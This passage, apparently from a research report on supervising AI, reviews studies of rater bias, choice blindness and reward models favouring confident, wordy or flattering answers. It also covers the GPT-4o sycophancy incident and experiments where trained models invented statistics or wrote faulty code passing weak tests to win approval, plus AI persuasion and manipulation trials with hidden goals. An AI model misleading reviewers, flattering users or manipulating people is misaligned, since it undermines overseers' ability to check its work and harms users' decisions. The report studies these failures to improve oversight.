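A reviewer of the payment code described earlier needs to write down intermediate results as well as have all the facts on one page. The people Halford and his colleagues tested had their graphs in front of them and still failed. After noting that a second attempt can follow a successful payment, the reviewer can remember that one fact instead of keeping track of the confirmation, the workers and the lock. A diagram could help further. In the agent's version of the code, an arrow from "second worker takes over" to "new request number" would show why the reviewer has to answer the two questions together.

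Notes are risky when people trust them too much. *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* describes experiments in which people stored information outside their heads, and experimenters secretly added to it. Participants rarely noticed and often came to remember the added information as their own. Similarly, if an agent keeps a supervisor's checklist and ticks "lock checked" by mistake, the supervisor may later remember having checked the lock. Writing the evidence beside each tick, such as the line of code that sets the lock's time limit, would make the mistake easier to find.

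### Thinking aloud and explaining

A note about a lock records something in the code, but raters who explain a preference are reporting on their own minds, which people do much less reliably. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment with four identical pairs of stockings. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recounts that people preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and the reasons people gave were based on differences that did not exist.

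Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little direct access to the processes behind their choices. A rater might prefer an answer because it is longer, but sincerely say they preferred it because it is more accurate.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that psychologists were lumping together very different kinds of report. People who think aloud say what they are already thinking, such as "thirty seconds for the lock, forty for the bank". Ericsson and Simon expected this to slow people down but not otherwise affect their work. People who explain themselves have to give reasons they may not have been thinking about, and this can change how they think.

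*Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) pooled 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke as they worked with people who worked in silence. The effect of thinking aloud on performance was indistinguishable from zero (a correlation of −.03). Describing or explaining one's thoughts improved performance on average. Every kind of spoken report tended to make the work take longer.

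This is reassuring for employers who ask reviewers to explain their work, at least on tasks that have a right answer. But a reviewer can explain their thinking without harming the judgement and still leave out the thought that decided it. A recording of a reviewer thinking aloud is therefore better evidence of what they looked at than of why they approved the code.

### Problems that are harder to solve out loud

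Talking can do harm on some tasks even when its average effect is near zero. In *Thoughts Beyond Words*, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) studied insight problems, which people can solve but usually get stuck on until the answer suddenly comes to them. In one puzzle, a man dies in a car accident, and the doctor who receives his injured son says the boy is the doctor's own child. The answer is that the doctor is the boy's mother.

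In their first experiment, Schooler and colleagues interrupted people partway through solving problems and had some of them write down their strategies. Those people then solved fewer problems than people who spent the break on something unrelated. A second experiment ruled out that the break itself had helped the others. In the third, even thinking aloud reduced success on insight problems, though it made no difference to ordinary ones. In the fourth, the harm remained when the experimenters encouraged people to consider other approaches. Schooler and colleagues suggest that talking keeps attention on ideas already in working memory, while solving an insight problem requires retrieving a less obvious idea.

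Later studies disagree. *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems* (2025) reviews several, including two by Fleck and Weisberg in which thinking aloud did no harm. Ball and colleagues (2015) found that thinking aloud did not lower final solution rates, but people who thought aloud lagged until more than halfway through the time allowed. A generous time limit may therefore hide the effect.

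The 2025 paper also reports a new experiment with 120 students in Milan. Half got an insight problem: move one of the five lines in a drawing of a deer to make the deer look in a different direction. The others had to replace letters with numbers to make a sum come out right. Talking while working made students worse at the deer problem and much better at the sum. The experimenters asked students to explain their procedure and prompted anyone who fell silent for 15 seconds, so this was more than ordinary thinking aloud. The experiment used only one problem of each kind, so the result may also depend on the particular puzzles.

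Much of a reviewer's work is closer to the sum, so talking through it should help or do little harm. But a reviewer may have to drop an assumption to see that an agent has answered the wrong question, which is more like the deer. None of these studies tested reviewers, but reading the work once in silence before talking through it would be an easy precaution.

### Jam and bank robbers

Explaining may do more damage to judgements of taste. Schooler and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler in which people rated brands of strawberry jam. Those who just tasted and rated the jams agreed quite well with experts from *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products, but those who wrote down their reasons before rating showed little agreement with them.

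The second group's ratings fit their written reasons closely, so anyone who checked one against the other would have thought the judgements sound. Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people based their ratings on whatever they could put into words and ignored the rest. Someone who has to give reasons may look for the option that is easiest to defend instead of the best one.

This experiment doesn't prove that giving reasons made anyone's taste wrong, because people can reasonably disagree with a magazine about which jams are good. But a developer who collects ratings of style usually wants to know what users will like, and users decide whether they like an answer without first writing down their reasons.

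The best-tested case is memory for faces. In 1990 Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some then wrote a description of the robber, while others listed US states and their capitals. The people who had described him were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up of eight photographs. The psychologists called this verbal overshadowing.

Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in many laboratories that had committed to their methods in advance. The first round reversed two steps by mistake, so participants described the robber right after the video and then did a crossword for 20 minutes before the line-up. The second round used the original order, with the crossword before the description.

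| When people described the robber | Laboratories | Fall in correct choices, in percentage points (95% interval) | Fall in the matching 1990 experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right after the video, 20 minutes before the line-up | 31 | 4.0 (0.9 to 7.2) | 22 |
| 20 minutes after the video, right before the line-up | 22 | 16.3 (12.1 to 20.5) | 25 |

The effect was clear in the second arrangement, where all 22 laboratories found it, but small in the first. Moving the crossword changed two delays at once, so the results cannot show which delay matters.

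They also leave open whether describing a face damages memory for it. Among people who got the line-up wrong, those who had described the robber were more likely to say he wasn't there and less likely to accuse an innocent man. Describing him may only have made them more reluctant to pick anyone. Because the robber was in every line-up, that reluctance could only lower their scores, but in a line-up without him it would have prevented false accusations. If having to write a reason also makes supervisors more reluctant to approve, requiring one could be useful before an irreversible command.

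### Raters who defended the wrong answer

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenters secretly handed over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and many gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they had not made. The psychologists called this choice blindness. In a later survey on moral questions, experimenters secretly reversed some of people's answers. People noticed between a third and a half of these reversals, perhaps because they had firmer opinions on moral questions.

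Wu repeated the trick with the kind of comparison that raters make in RLHF. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 pairs of chatbot answers and picked the better answer in each. On some trials, Wu then showed them the chosen answer alone on a second page and asked for a reason. Four times per person, this page instead showed the rejected answer under a heading that identified it as the participant's choice.

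Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants never objected. In one case, the question was why people call Lucifer the morning star. The participant chose an answer that mentioned the planet Venus, then saw one that called Lucifer himself a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised the second answer as "specific and accurate".

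| Reason given after a swap | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Said that this was not the answer they had chosen | 18 | 9% |
| Described the answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the answer now on the screen | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to fit either, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

Wu stresses that 91% of swaps went undetected, but the participants' reasons suggest a less dramatic interpretation. The 69 people in the second row gave reasons that fit their original choice, so they may have remembered it and hardly looked at the new page. Only 42 reasons clearly support the wrong answer. Some participants may also have noticed a swap and said nothing, since nine who never objected during the task described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Language models did most of the sorting of reasons, and Wu acknowledges that having human coders check a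 sample would strengthen it.

Choice blindness shows that a written reason is a poor test of a rating. The reasons people gave after an unnoticed swap were as long as the others and took as long to write, so a manager who reads them to find careless raters would learn little. Choice blindness doesn't show that 91% of ratings are wrong, because the swaps took place after people had chosen, and a real rating platform would already have saved the original choice. The low agreement with the dataset's existing labels is better evidence that the ratings were unreliable. Participants matched those labels on only 56% of pairs, when tossing a coin would give 50%.

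Defending the wrong choice may also have a lasting effect. Wu cites experiments in which people came to prefer faces they had been tricked into defending, and in which reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote. A rating page that accidentally displays the wrong answer could therefore influence later ratings.

Wu also told 15 language models, in a calm tone, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials. But when a model's first reply gave its choice without reasons, four of the 15 became much easier to fool. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. For these models, written reasons provided something to check the claim against, as a reviewer's notes do. The reasons could serve this purpose whether or not they were the true cause of the choice.

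### What reversed labels do to a reward model

To test how much unreliable ratings matter, Wu trained reward models on a public dataset of 160,800 rated pairs after reversing some randomly chosen labels. These were not the labels that participants had failed to defend correctly.

Reversing about 16% of labels halved the average lead of preferred answers over rejected ones in a small model, and reversing about 33% did the same in a larger one. Yet the small model's accuracy in ranking test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and 4.5 points with 30%.

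The reward-model formula explains most of this. Suppose raters pick A over B 95% of the time, which gives A a lead of about 3. If one label in six is reversed at random, A wins about 80% of the recorded comparisons (0.95 × 5/6 + 0.05 × 1/6), and its lead falls by about half, to 1.4, but A is still ahead. A smaller lead is therefore weaker evidence of damage than it seems, though it leaves close pairs more exposed to other errors.

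Wu found that reversing labels did more damage when the two answers were close. Reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest gap between answers changed the small model's ranking of 40% of test pairs, compared with about 20% when the same number of labels were chosen at random. This result is more worrying because raters are probably least reliable on close pairs. However, Wu reversed every label in that group, whereas an undecided rater would get some right by chance.

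In another test, each reward model picked the best of up to 64 answers. When half of the training labels were reversed, the model's picks were no better than random, because such labels contain no information about quality. But the scores it gave its picks still rose as the number of answers increased. A developer who watched only those scores would think that training was working.

### Passing written reasoning between people

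In the experiments described above, one person was asked to put a judgement into words. Between 2018 and 2020, the research organisation Ought studied whether a group could solve a problem when each member saw only a small part of it and had to pass written work to the others. Ought hoped to learn whether splitting questions into parts could help people supervise AI.

Ought (2018) describes the first experiments, in which groups of seven to ten people answered reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance test. A participant usually had 90 seconds to answer a small question or divide it further. One person needs five to ten minutes for such a test question, but the groups needed at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few questions in their one-hour sessions. The time limit made people frantic, and Ought came to favour limiting how much they could read and write instead,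 for example to 400 characters.

Ought also had programmers solve mathematical puzzles in relay. Each worked for ten minutes, then left notes and code for the next. They made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles and solved four. Some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles alone, so the low success rate doesn't show how much harm the handovers did. But some people spent their whole ten minutes reading what others had tried, and in the longest chain, of 41 programmers, a one-line mistake stayed in the code until the end. The notes that helped gave a clear next step, restated the problem simply or included a test the next person could run.

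Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a harder set-up with a dishonest participant. A judge had to decide which of two experts was telling the truth about a music review but could read only 650 characters, roughly 100 words. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each produced two more answers, one honest and one misleading, and another judge chose between them in the same way. Quotations from the review were always genuine. Ought could not show that the set-up worked reliably. One case grew to 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people and still had no answer after more than two months.

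Ought (2020) then tried short arguments about film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert who had read the whole review wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, and supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step, and Ought accepted a claim only if the judges thought every step was probably valid.

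People could not tell true claims from false ones when they saw only the claim. With the full arguments, the method classified 34 of 49 claims correctly (69%). It accepted 11 claims, ten of which were true, but rejected 14 other true ones. Ought chose the cutoffs behind the 69% figure after seeing the data, and accuracy fell to 59% or 55% with other cutoffs. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

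Requiring every step to pass means that some sound arguments will be rejected. Arguments had about four steps on average. If judges pass a sound step 90% of the time, a sound four-step argument passes only 66% of the time (0.9^4), and longer arguments pass less often.

The method also let through some false claims. Ought examined nine of them and found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight. One claim was that Ebert was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting steps said that he emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Both sounded right, but his excitement was about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations and a quotation cannot show that evidence is missing.

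Other failures came from evidence that was hard to quote. One review implied that a film was good through a paragraph about its heroine's bad luck, though no sentence in it praised the film. Written steps left out much of this kind of evidence, just as the people who rated jam seem to have ignored what they couldn't describe. Ought hoped that larger arguments and written rebuttals would fix some of these problems, but had not tested either.

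### When to ask for reasons

These experiments suggest that when to ask for reasons depends on the task. The suggestions below are inferences, since none of these studies tested them on people who supervise AI.

| Judgement | When to ask for reasons | What to write |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which of two answers has the better tone | After saving the rating | A short reason, with both answers still on the screen |
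| Whether a customer could pay twice | Before the verdict | Each condition, the evidence for it, and how the conditions affect one another |
| Whether an unfamiliar analysis has gone wrong somewhere | After one silent reading | Anything that seemed odd, then a check for each |
| Whether to approve an irreversible command | Before the verdict | What the command will destroy and how to restore it |

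Raters should be able to change a saved rating, because writing a reason sometimes makes them notice a mistake. The developer should keep both ratings. The second is probably better if raters often change their minds about facts after rereading, but if they change their minds about tone, they may only be matching the rating to what they could put into words.

Wu recommends having raters state their criteria before they choose. This suits factual accuracy, where a rater can decide in advance that an invented quotation counts against an answer. For style, it comes close to what Wilson and Schooler asked of people rating jam, and it could produce ratings that are consistent but poor at predicting what users like.

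A reason can be useful even if it didn't cause the verdict. If a reviewer rejects the payment code, saying that the lock expires after 30 seconds and the bank can take 40, a colleague can check both numbers. That is true even if the reviewer really rejected the code out of a vague dislike of the agent's style. If the reason given is that an answer "felt more helpful", the colleague has nothing to check. Employers should therefore judge reasons by whether someone else can check them, and give little weight to how fluent they are.

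Written reasoning is also slow, as Ought's groups found, so it makes sense to save it for decisions where a mistake would do serious harm. When work passes to another person, the notes should begin with the settled conclusions, the evidence for them and the next steps. They should also list what nobody has checked, since Ought's judges were worst at noticing what was missing.

A developer could test fairly cheaply whether the order of rating and explaining affects raters' judgements. Half of the raters would rate first and the other half would explain first, on pairs of answers where one contains a planted factual error. Around 400 ratings in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference between catching 50% and 60% of the errors, though the test would need somewhat more if each person contributes many ratings. To test judgements of tone, the developer would need a different standard,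 such as which answer a separate group of users chose without having to explain why.

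## Can the systems being judged sway their judges?

When people defend an answer they never chose, the mistake is their own. But supervisors mostly judge text that AI systems wrote, and developers train these systems on people's judgements. Raters favour some qualities, such as a confident tone, whoever wrote the answer. A system's influence on raters can also grow over time, because training rewards whatever wins approval or because somebody tells the system to persuade.

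These problems need different remedies. If raters like lists, a developer can measure that preference and correct for it. But a correction based on last year's answers may fail if each new model wins approval in a different way.

### What raters reward besides quality

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarises research finding that people prefer answers that agree with them and overestimate how factual assertive answers are, and that reward models favour longer answers. *compar:IA* (2026), about a French government website where people compare chatbots, warns that emojis and quick replies may also win votes. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

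People can prefer one answer over another for its style, even when they see little difference in substance. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), people judged notes by a person and an AI on language that demeans disabled people. They agreed with both about equally on individual sentences. When asked which annotator they preferred, 43.9% chose the AI and 23.4% chose the person, apparently because the AI's notes were better organised. That preference can be reasonable, since clear notes are more useful, but a developer who took the votes as a measure of accuracy would be misled.

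Length, tone and quality often go together, so researchers have to separate them. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model clearly favoured them (+0.36). On jargon and vagueness, reward models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time.

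So the human bias may be small and the trained model's bias large. One reason is that a reward model gives the same answer the same score every time. In the data used to train these reward models, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters picked the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. Under the reward-model formula, that is a lead of only 0.18 (the natural logarithm of 54.4/45.6). But if two answers differ only in jargon, that lead makes the one with jargon win every comparison.

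Reward models also penalize expressions of uncertainty. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that every reward model tested scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. When the correct answer contained a hedge, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Training a system against such a reward model teaches it to hide its uncertainty, which is often what a supervisor most needs to know.

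### How picking the best answer enlarges a bias

Suppose that the rating of an answer is

rating = quality + b × confidence + noise

where b is the number of rating points that one extra point of confidence earns. Let b be 0.5, so raters care twice as much about a point of quality. Suppose a model's answers to one question typically vary by 1 point in quality and 2 in confidence, since it is easier to change the tone of an answer than to improve it. The noise typically varies by 1.41 points, and the three are independent and follow the usual bell curve. Ratings then have a standard deviation of 2, the square root of 1² + (0.5 × 2)² + 1.41².

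A developer now draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest rating. That rating is on average k standard deviations above the mean, where k is about 1.03 for four answers, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64. Quality rises on average by k × 1²/2, or half of k, and confidence rises by k × (0.5 × 2²)/2, or k.

| Answers to choose from | Rise in quality | Rise in confidence | Rise in rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
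| 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 16 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 64 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 4.7 |

Raters give confidence half as much weight as quality, but confidence rises twice as fast because the answers vary more in confidence than in quality. Only a quarter of the rise in the rating comes from better answers. Averaging over many raters would remove the noise and make both traits rise faster, but confidence would still rise twice as fast as quality.

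The result is worse when a task is beyond the model. If all 16 answers are equally poor, picking the highest-rated one raises confidence by about two points but does not improve quality. If answers instead varied as much in quality as in confidence, quality would rise twice as fast. The damage a bias does therefore depends on what the model can change.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general version, which doesn't need bell curves. They study sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell people what they want to hear rather than what is true. When a developer picks the best of N answers, the share that agrees with a user's false belief changes by

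N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

Here A is 1 if an answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it doesn't, U is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than that answer, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. With 16 answers, only those near the top have much weight. An answer that beats 90% of the others gets a weight of 0.9^15, or about 0.2, while one that beats half gets 0.5^15, which is practically zero.

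Suppose that 30% of a model's answers agree with a false belief, but 60% of its highest-scoring tenth do. The highest-scoring of 16 answers comes from that tenth about 81% of the time, so it agrees with the belief about 54% of the time. This can happen even if agreeing answers score lower on average than corrections, as long as a few agreeing answers score very well.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. For each of many questions in which the user had suggested something false, they collected 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the rest. Training on ratings therefore doesn't always increase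 sycophancy, and should reduce it on most of these questions.

### Convincing raters without being right more often

The best-known test of whether this process misleads real people is an older study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models and had people judge the models' work from before and after the training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program, and could run it and write tests for it.

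After the systems were trained, people approved their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was hardly ever more correct. People also made more mistakes in judging it.

| Task, and what training rewarded | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong work accepted, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, a reward model based on ratings of similar answers | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
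| Reading, a reward model based on general chatbot ratings | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

In the first row, readers did worse than chance. The trained models invented statistics, quoted the passage selectively and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. One program looked better to the person judging it than the untrained model's version, even though it passed 27% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's version passed 58%.

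The judges made an effort. They earned more for correct verdicts, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But judges on the reading task had too little time to read a whole passage. A passage had about 5,000 tokens, which takes about 17 minutes to read at the average speed that Long and colleagues cite. In three minutes a judge could read less than a fifth of it, so most had to rely on the model's argument.

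The programming result is also less about human feedback than the paper's title suggests, because no person rated programs during training. Wen and colleagues rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests. The result is therefore also a warning about training on incomplete tests.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the work was actually correct. These models became more accurate, and their errors misled people far less often. That supports the current practice of training on checkable results in mathematics and programming, provided the checks are thorough. The exact error rates probably don't apply to current models, which are far more capable than the roughly seven-billion-parameter models in these experiments. Later research has traced part of the problem to reward models that score agreement, jargon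 or confidence more highly than people do.

### Flattery in a released product

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger and doubts. The company began to withdraw it three days later. It explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which had probably weakened another reward that limited flattery. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the standard tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it.

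The trial could not have caught the problem because it measured the same approval that had caused it. Testers noticed something wrong, but they had only a vague impression and no numbers to support it.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested whether users prefer a flatterer. They used instructions to make GPT-5.4-mini objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and kept an ordinary version for comparison. In an automated test, a simulated user repeatedly pushed each version towards a false answer. The objective version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

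Two hundred people then discussed topics such as the four-day week with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, they rated the objective version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. They also found the objective version less respectful, though its instructions told it to be respectful. A developer who chose between these versions by user ratings would reject the one that best resists pressure.

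However, Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so nobody in the study knowingly preferred a wrong answer. The objective version may also have sounded colder, which would lower its ratings even if people don't mind disagreement. The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one. More flattery may stop winning approval beyond a certain point, which would limit how far training on ratings pushes a model toward flattery.

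The harm to users was hard to detect. People changed their opinions about equally often with every version. In a separate study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the versions, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ measurably between versions, although another AI model did the grading. The tasks were also easy, such as complaining about a pair of headphones, which few people need expert criticism to do.

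The effects are clearer when AI gives advice about personal conflicts. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people who read sycophantic replies about an imagined conflict were 28% less willing to repair it than those who read non-sycophantic replies. In live chats, people were 10% less willing after talking to the sycophantic model. Yet they trusted it more, rated its answers higher and were more likely to want to use it again.

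Ratings from ordinary use fit this pattern, with one exception. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on conversations with Claude against whether each conversation risked disempowering the user, for example by distorting their picture of reality or taking over their decisions. Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more favourably than average. Ratings were still above average when there were signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief. But they were well below average when users had acted on the AI's advice or value judgements in ways that didn't fit their own values. People seem to notice the harm once they have to live with a decision, but not while they only believe something false.

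### Systems told to persuade

A chatbot may flatter its users only because training rewarded approval. Researchers have also told AI systems to be persuasive, to find out how much influence the systems can have when someone intends it.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a control group, models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions 8.3 points more, and models told to focus on facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points more. Adapting the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average, and a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points.

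One of their methods closely resembles picking the best of n answers. They trained a reward model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to choose among at least 12 candidates at each turn. For open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

Other changes reduce accuracy more. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the combination of methods that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated to be most persuasive, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. But the false claims did not seem to be what made the models persuasive, since telling a model to make up facts did not make it more persuasive. Models appear to run out of accurate things to say when they have to make many claims.

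*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. Among people who at first opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader.

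The AI's main advantage was volume. It replied almost at once with 294 words on average, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether listeners thought their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

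Manipulation gets around a person's reasoning or misleads it, so giving someone many facts is not necessarily manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study of manipulation with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. In one group, the model had a hidden goal and was told to use tricks such as guilt, fear or false urgency. In another, it had the same goal but was told not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards.

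In the conversations about policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative tricks when it was told to use them, and 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Yet telling the model to manipulate people often made no measurable difference to how many changed their minds or acted. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, and casting doubt on people's surroundings with more, though these are only correlations. A monitor that counts manipulative phrases would therefore be a poor measure of a system's influence.

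The effects also varied by subject, and were strongest for investments and weakest for health. On health, the model without instructions to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preference. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards made it dull on health, and that the health cards, which looked like reviews by other users, were unusually convincing.

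### Do results about opinions apply to people who review work?

Political opinions are in one respect easy to sway, because no test can settle whether a country should have a four-day week, and a participant in an online study loses nothing by changing their mind. A reviewer who approves faulty payment code, by contrast, may hear from angry customers. The models in the persuasion experiments were also told to persuade, whereas an agent is usually told to finish a task.

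In the 2026 study, knowing more about an issue gave people limited protection. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less knowledgeable people and 5.4 points among more knowledgeable ones. But the participants were members of the public who differed in their grasp of the news, so the comparison is weak evidence of how easily an AI could sway a payments engineer reading payment code.

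Other features of the experiments make them more relevant to supervision. An agent can give its supervisor far more than 37 claims in an afternoon, and the supervisor can hold only three or four unfamiliar items in mind at a time. The persuasive effects faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but an approval takes effect immediately, so the code may have been running for months by the time a reviewer's confidence in an agent's summary has worn off.

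The students in Wen and colleagues' study are the closest match, because they knew the subject, had tools for checking and earned more for being right. They still accepted 48% of the trained model's faulty programs. I therefore expect expertise to reduce a persuasive system's influence on its reviewers, but not to remove it when they have to hurry.

### What helps people resist

The same study also has some of the best evidence that people can resist being swayed. Three to five people with no time limit supplied the correct answer to each reading question. So people could answer the questions, and the judges who went wrong mainly lacked time to look at the evidence. The programs' faults could also be detected, since the full test set averaged 34 tests per problem, compared with the 2.4 that students wrote in the pilot study.

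The effect of incentives is harder to assess. Wen and colleagues paid judges $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one. The bonus could motivate judges to use their three minutes well, but it didn't give them more time. Errors still rose, and since every judge was offered the bonus, the study can't show how much worse they would have done without it.

People also respond sensibly to an honest signal of doubt. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), participants accepted 59% of an AI partner's mistakes. When the experimenters added a hedge to exactly those mistakes, acceptance fell to 34%, while acceptance of correct statements barely changed (79% and 74%). When the AI itself decided where to hedge, about three in ten of its hedges fell on correct statements, and the benefit was no longer statistically significant. Training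 that discourages hedging therefore removes a warning that supervisors can use when it is accurate.

### Collecting ratings that are harder to sway

The votes on Claude conversations suggest waiting to collect ratings until people know how a decision turned out. *RLHS* (2025) proposes this for chatbots that advise customers. A rating at the end of a chat rewards the chatbot for making a customer expect to be happy with a purchase. Instead, the customer would give a rating after making a decision and seeing the result. Because real results can take months, another language model may simulate them.

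For the payment code, a developer could ask for a rating a week after release, when the rater can check the records to see whether anyone paid twice. This removes much of the reward for sounding right. But a good decision can turn out badly through chance, and rare faults may not appear within a week. A simulated result is only another model's prediction, and that model may miss the same problems as the first.

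Hiding an answer's author and votes stops raters from favouring a famous name or following the crowd. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), which compares AI answers with real ones from an online platform, hides both on its rating page, along with the date, and shows the two answers in random order. Raters can still recognise a familiar style, however, and the arguments can still sway them. Telling people that an AI wrote a message doesn't seem to protect them either, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive.

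Who the rater is may matter more. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people who rate answers to their own questions reward agreement more than outsiders do, because they share the misconception in the question. The researchers haven't tested this, but a developer could easily do so by having both the people who asked and outsiders rate the same pairs of answers.

The most direct way to deal with the bias is to check facts separately from style. One person, or a program, could list an answer's factual claims in plain wording and check each against a source, while someone else rates the tone. In the earlier example, confidence rose two points for each point of quality when b was 0.5, but it would rise only 0.4 points if the plain wording reduced b to 0.1. The plain version has to be faithful, though, because dropping a "probably" changes the claim.

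Developers can also correct the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the wordier, vaguer or more flattering version of an answer was labelled worse. This reduced the rate at which reward models disagreed with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%.

Limiting length is probably the simplest measure for agents. In the debater study, holding the AI to human speed and length removed about four points of its persuasive effect, and a summary with 12 claims is much easier to check than one with 37. The limit should apply to the agent's argument for its work, not to the evidence, which the reviewer may need in full.

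A developer can test whether these measures work by showing raters two versions of the same answer that differ only in tone. If tone doesn't sway the raters, they should choose each version about half the time, and 400 ratings are enough to estimate the share to within about five percentage points. The developer should repeat the test with other features after each round of training, because the training may have reinforced something else that raters like.

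## Does AI help correct a supervisor's mistakes or pass on its own?

An AI system can mislead its supervisor just by being wrong when asked for help, even if it doesn't flatter or persuade anyone. The plan to extend human judgement with AI help assumes that supervisors who get help will catch more mistakes. If they adopt the helper's mistakes instead, the developer gets the AI's opinion again rather than an independent human check.

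Automation bias could cause this, since people who give a machine's answer too much credit will also accept its errors. Anchoring could also cause it, since people tend to stay close to the first answer they see, even after thinking the question through.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

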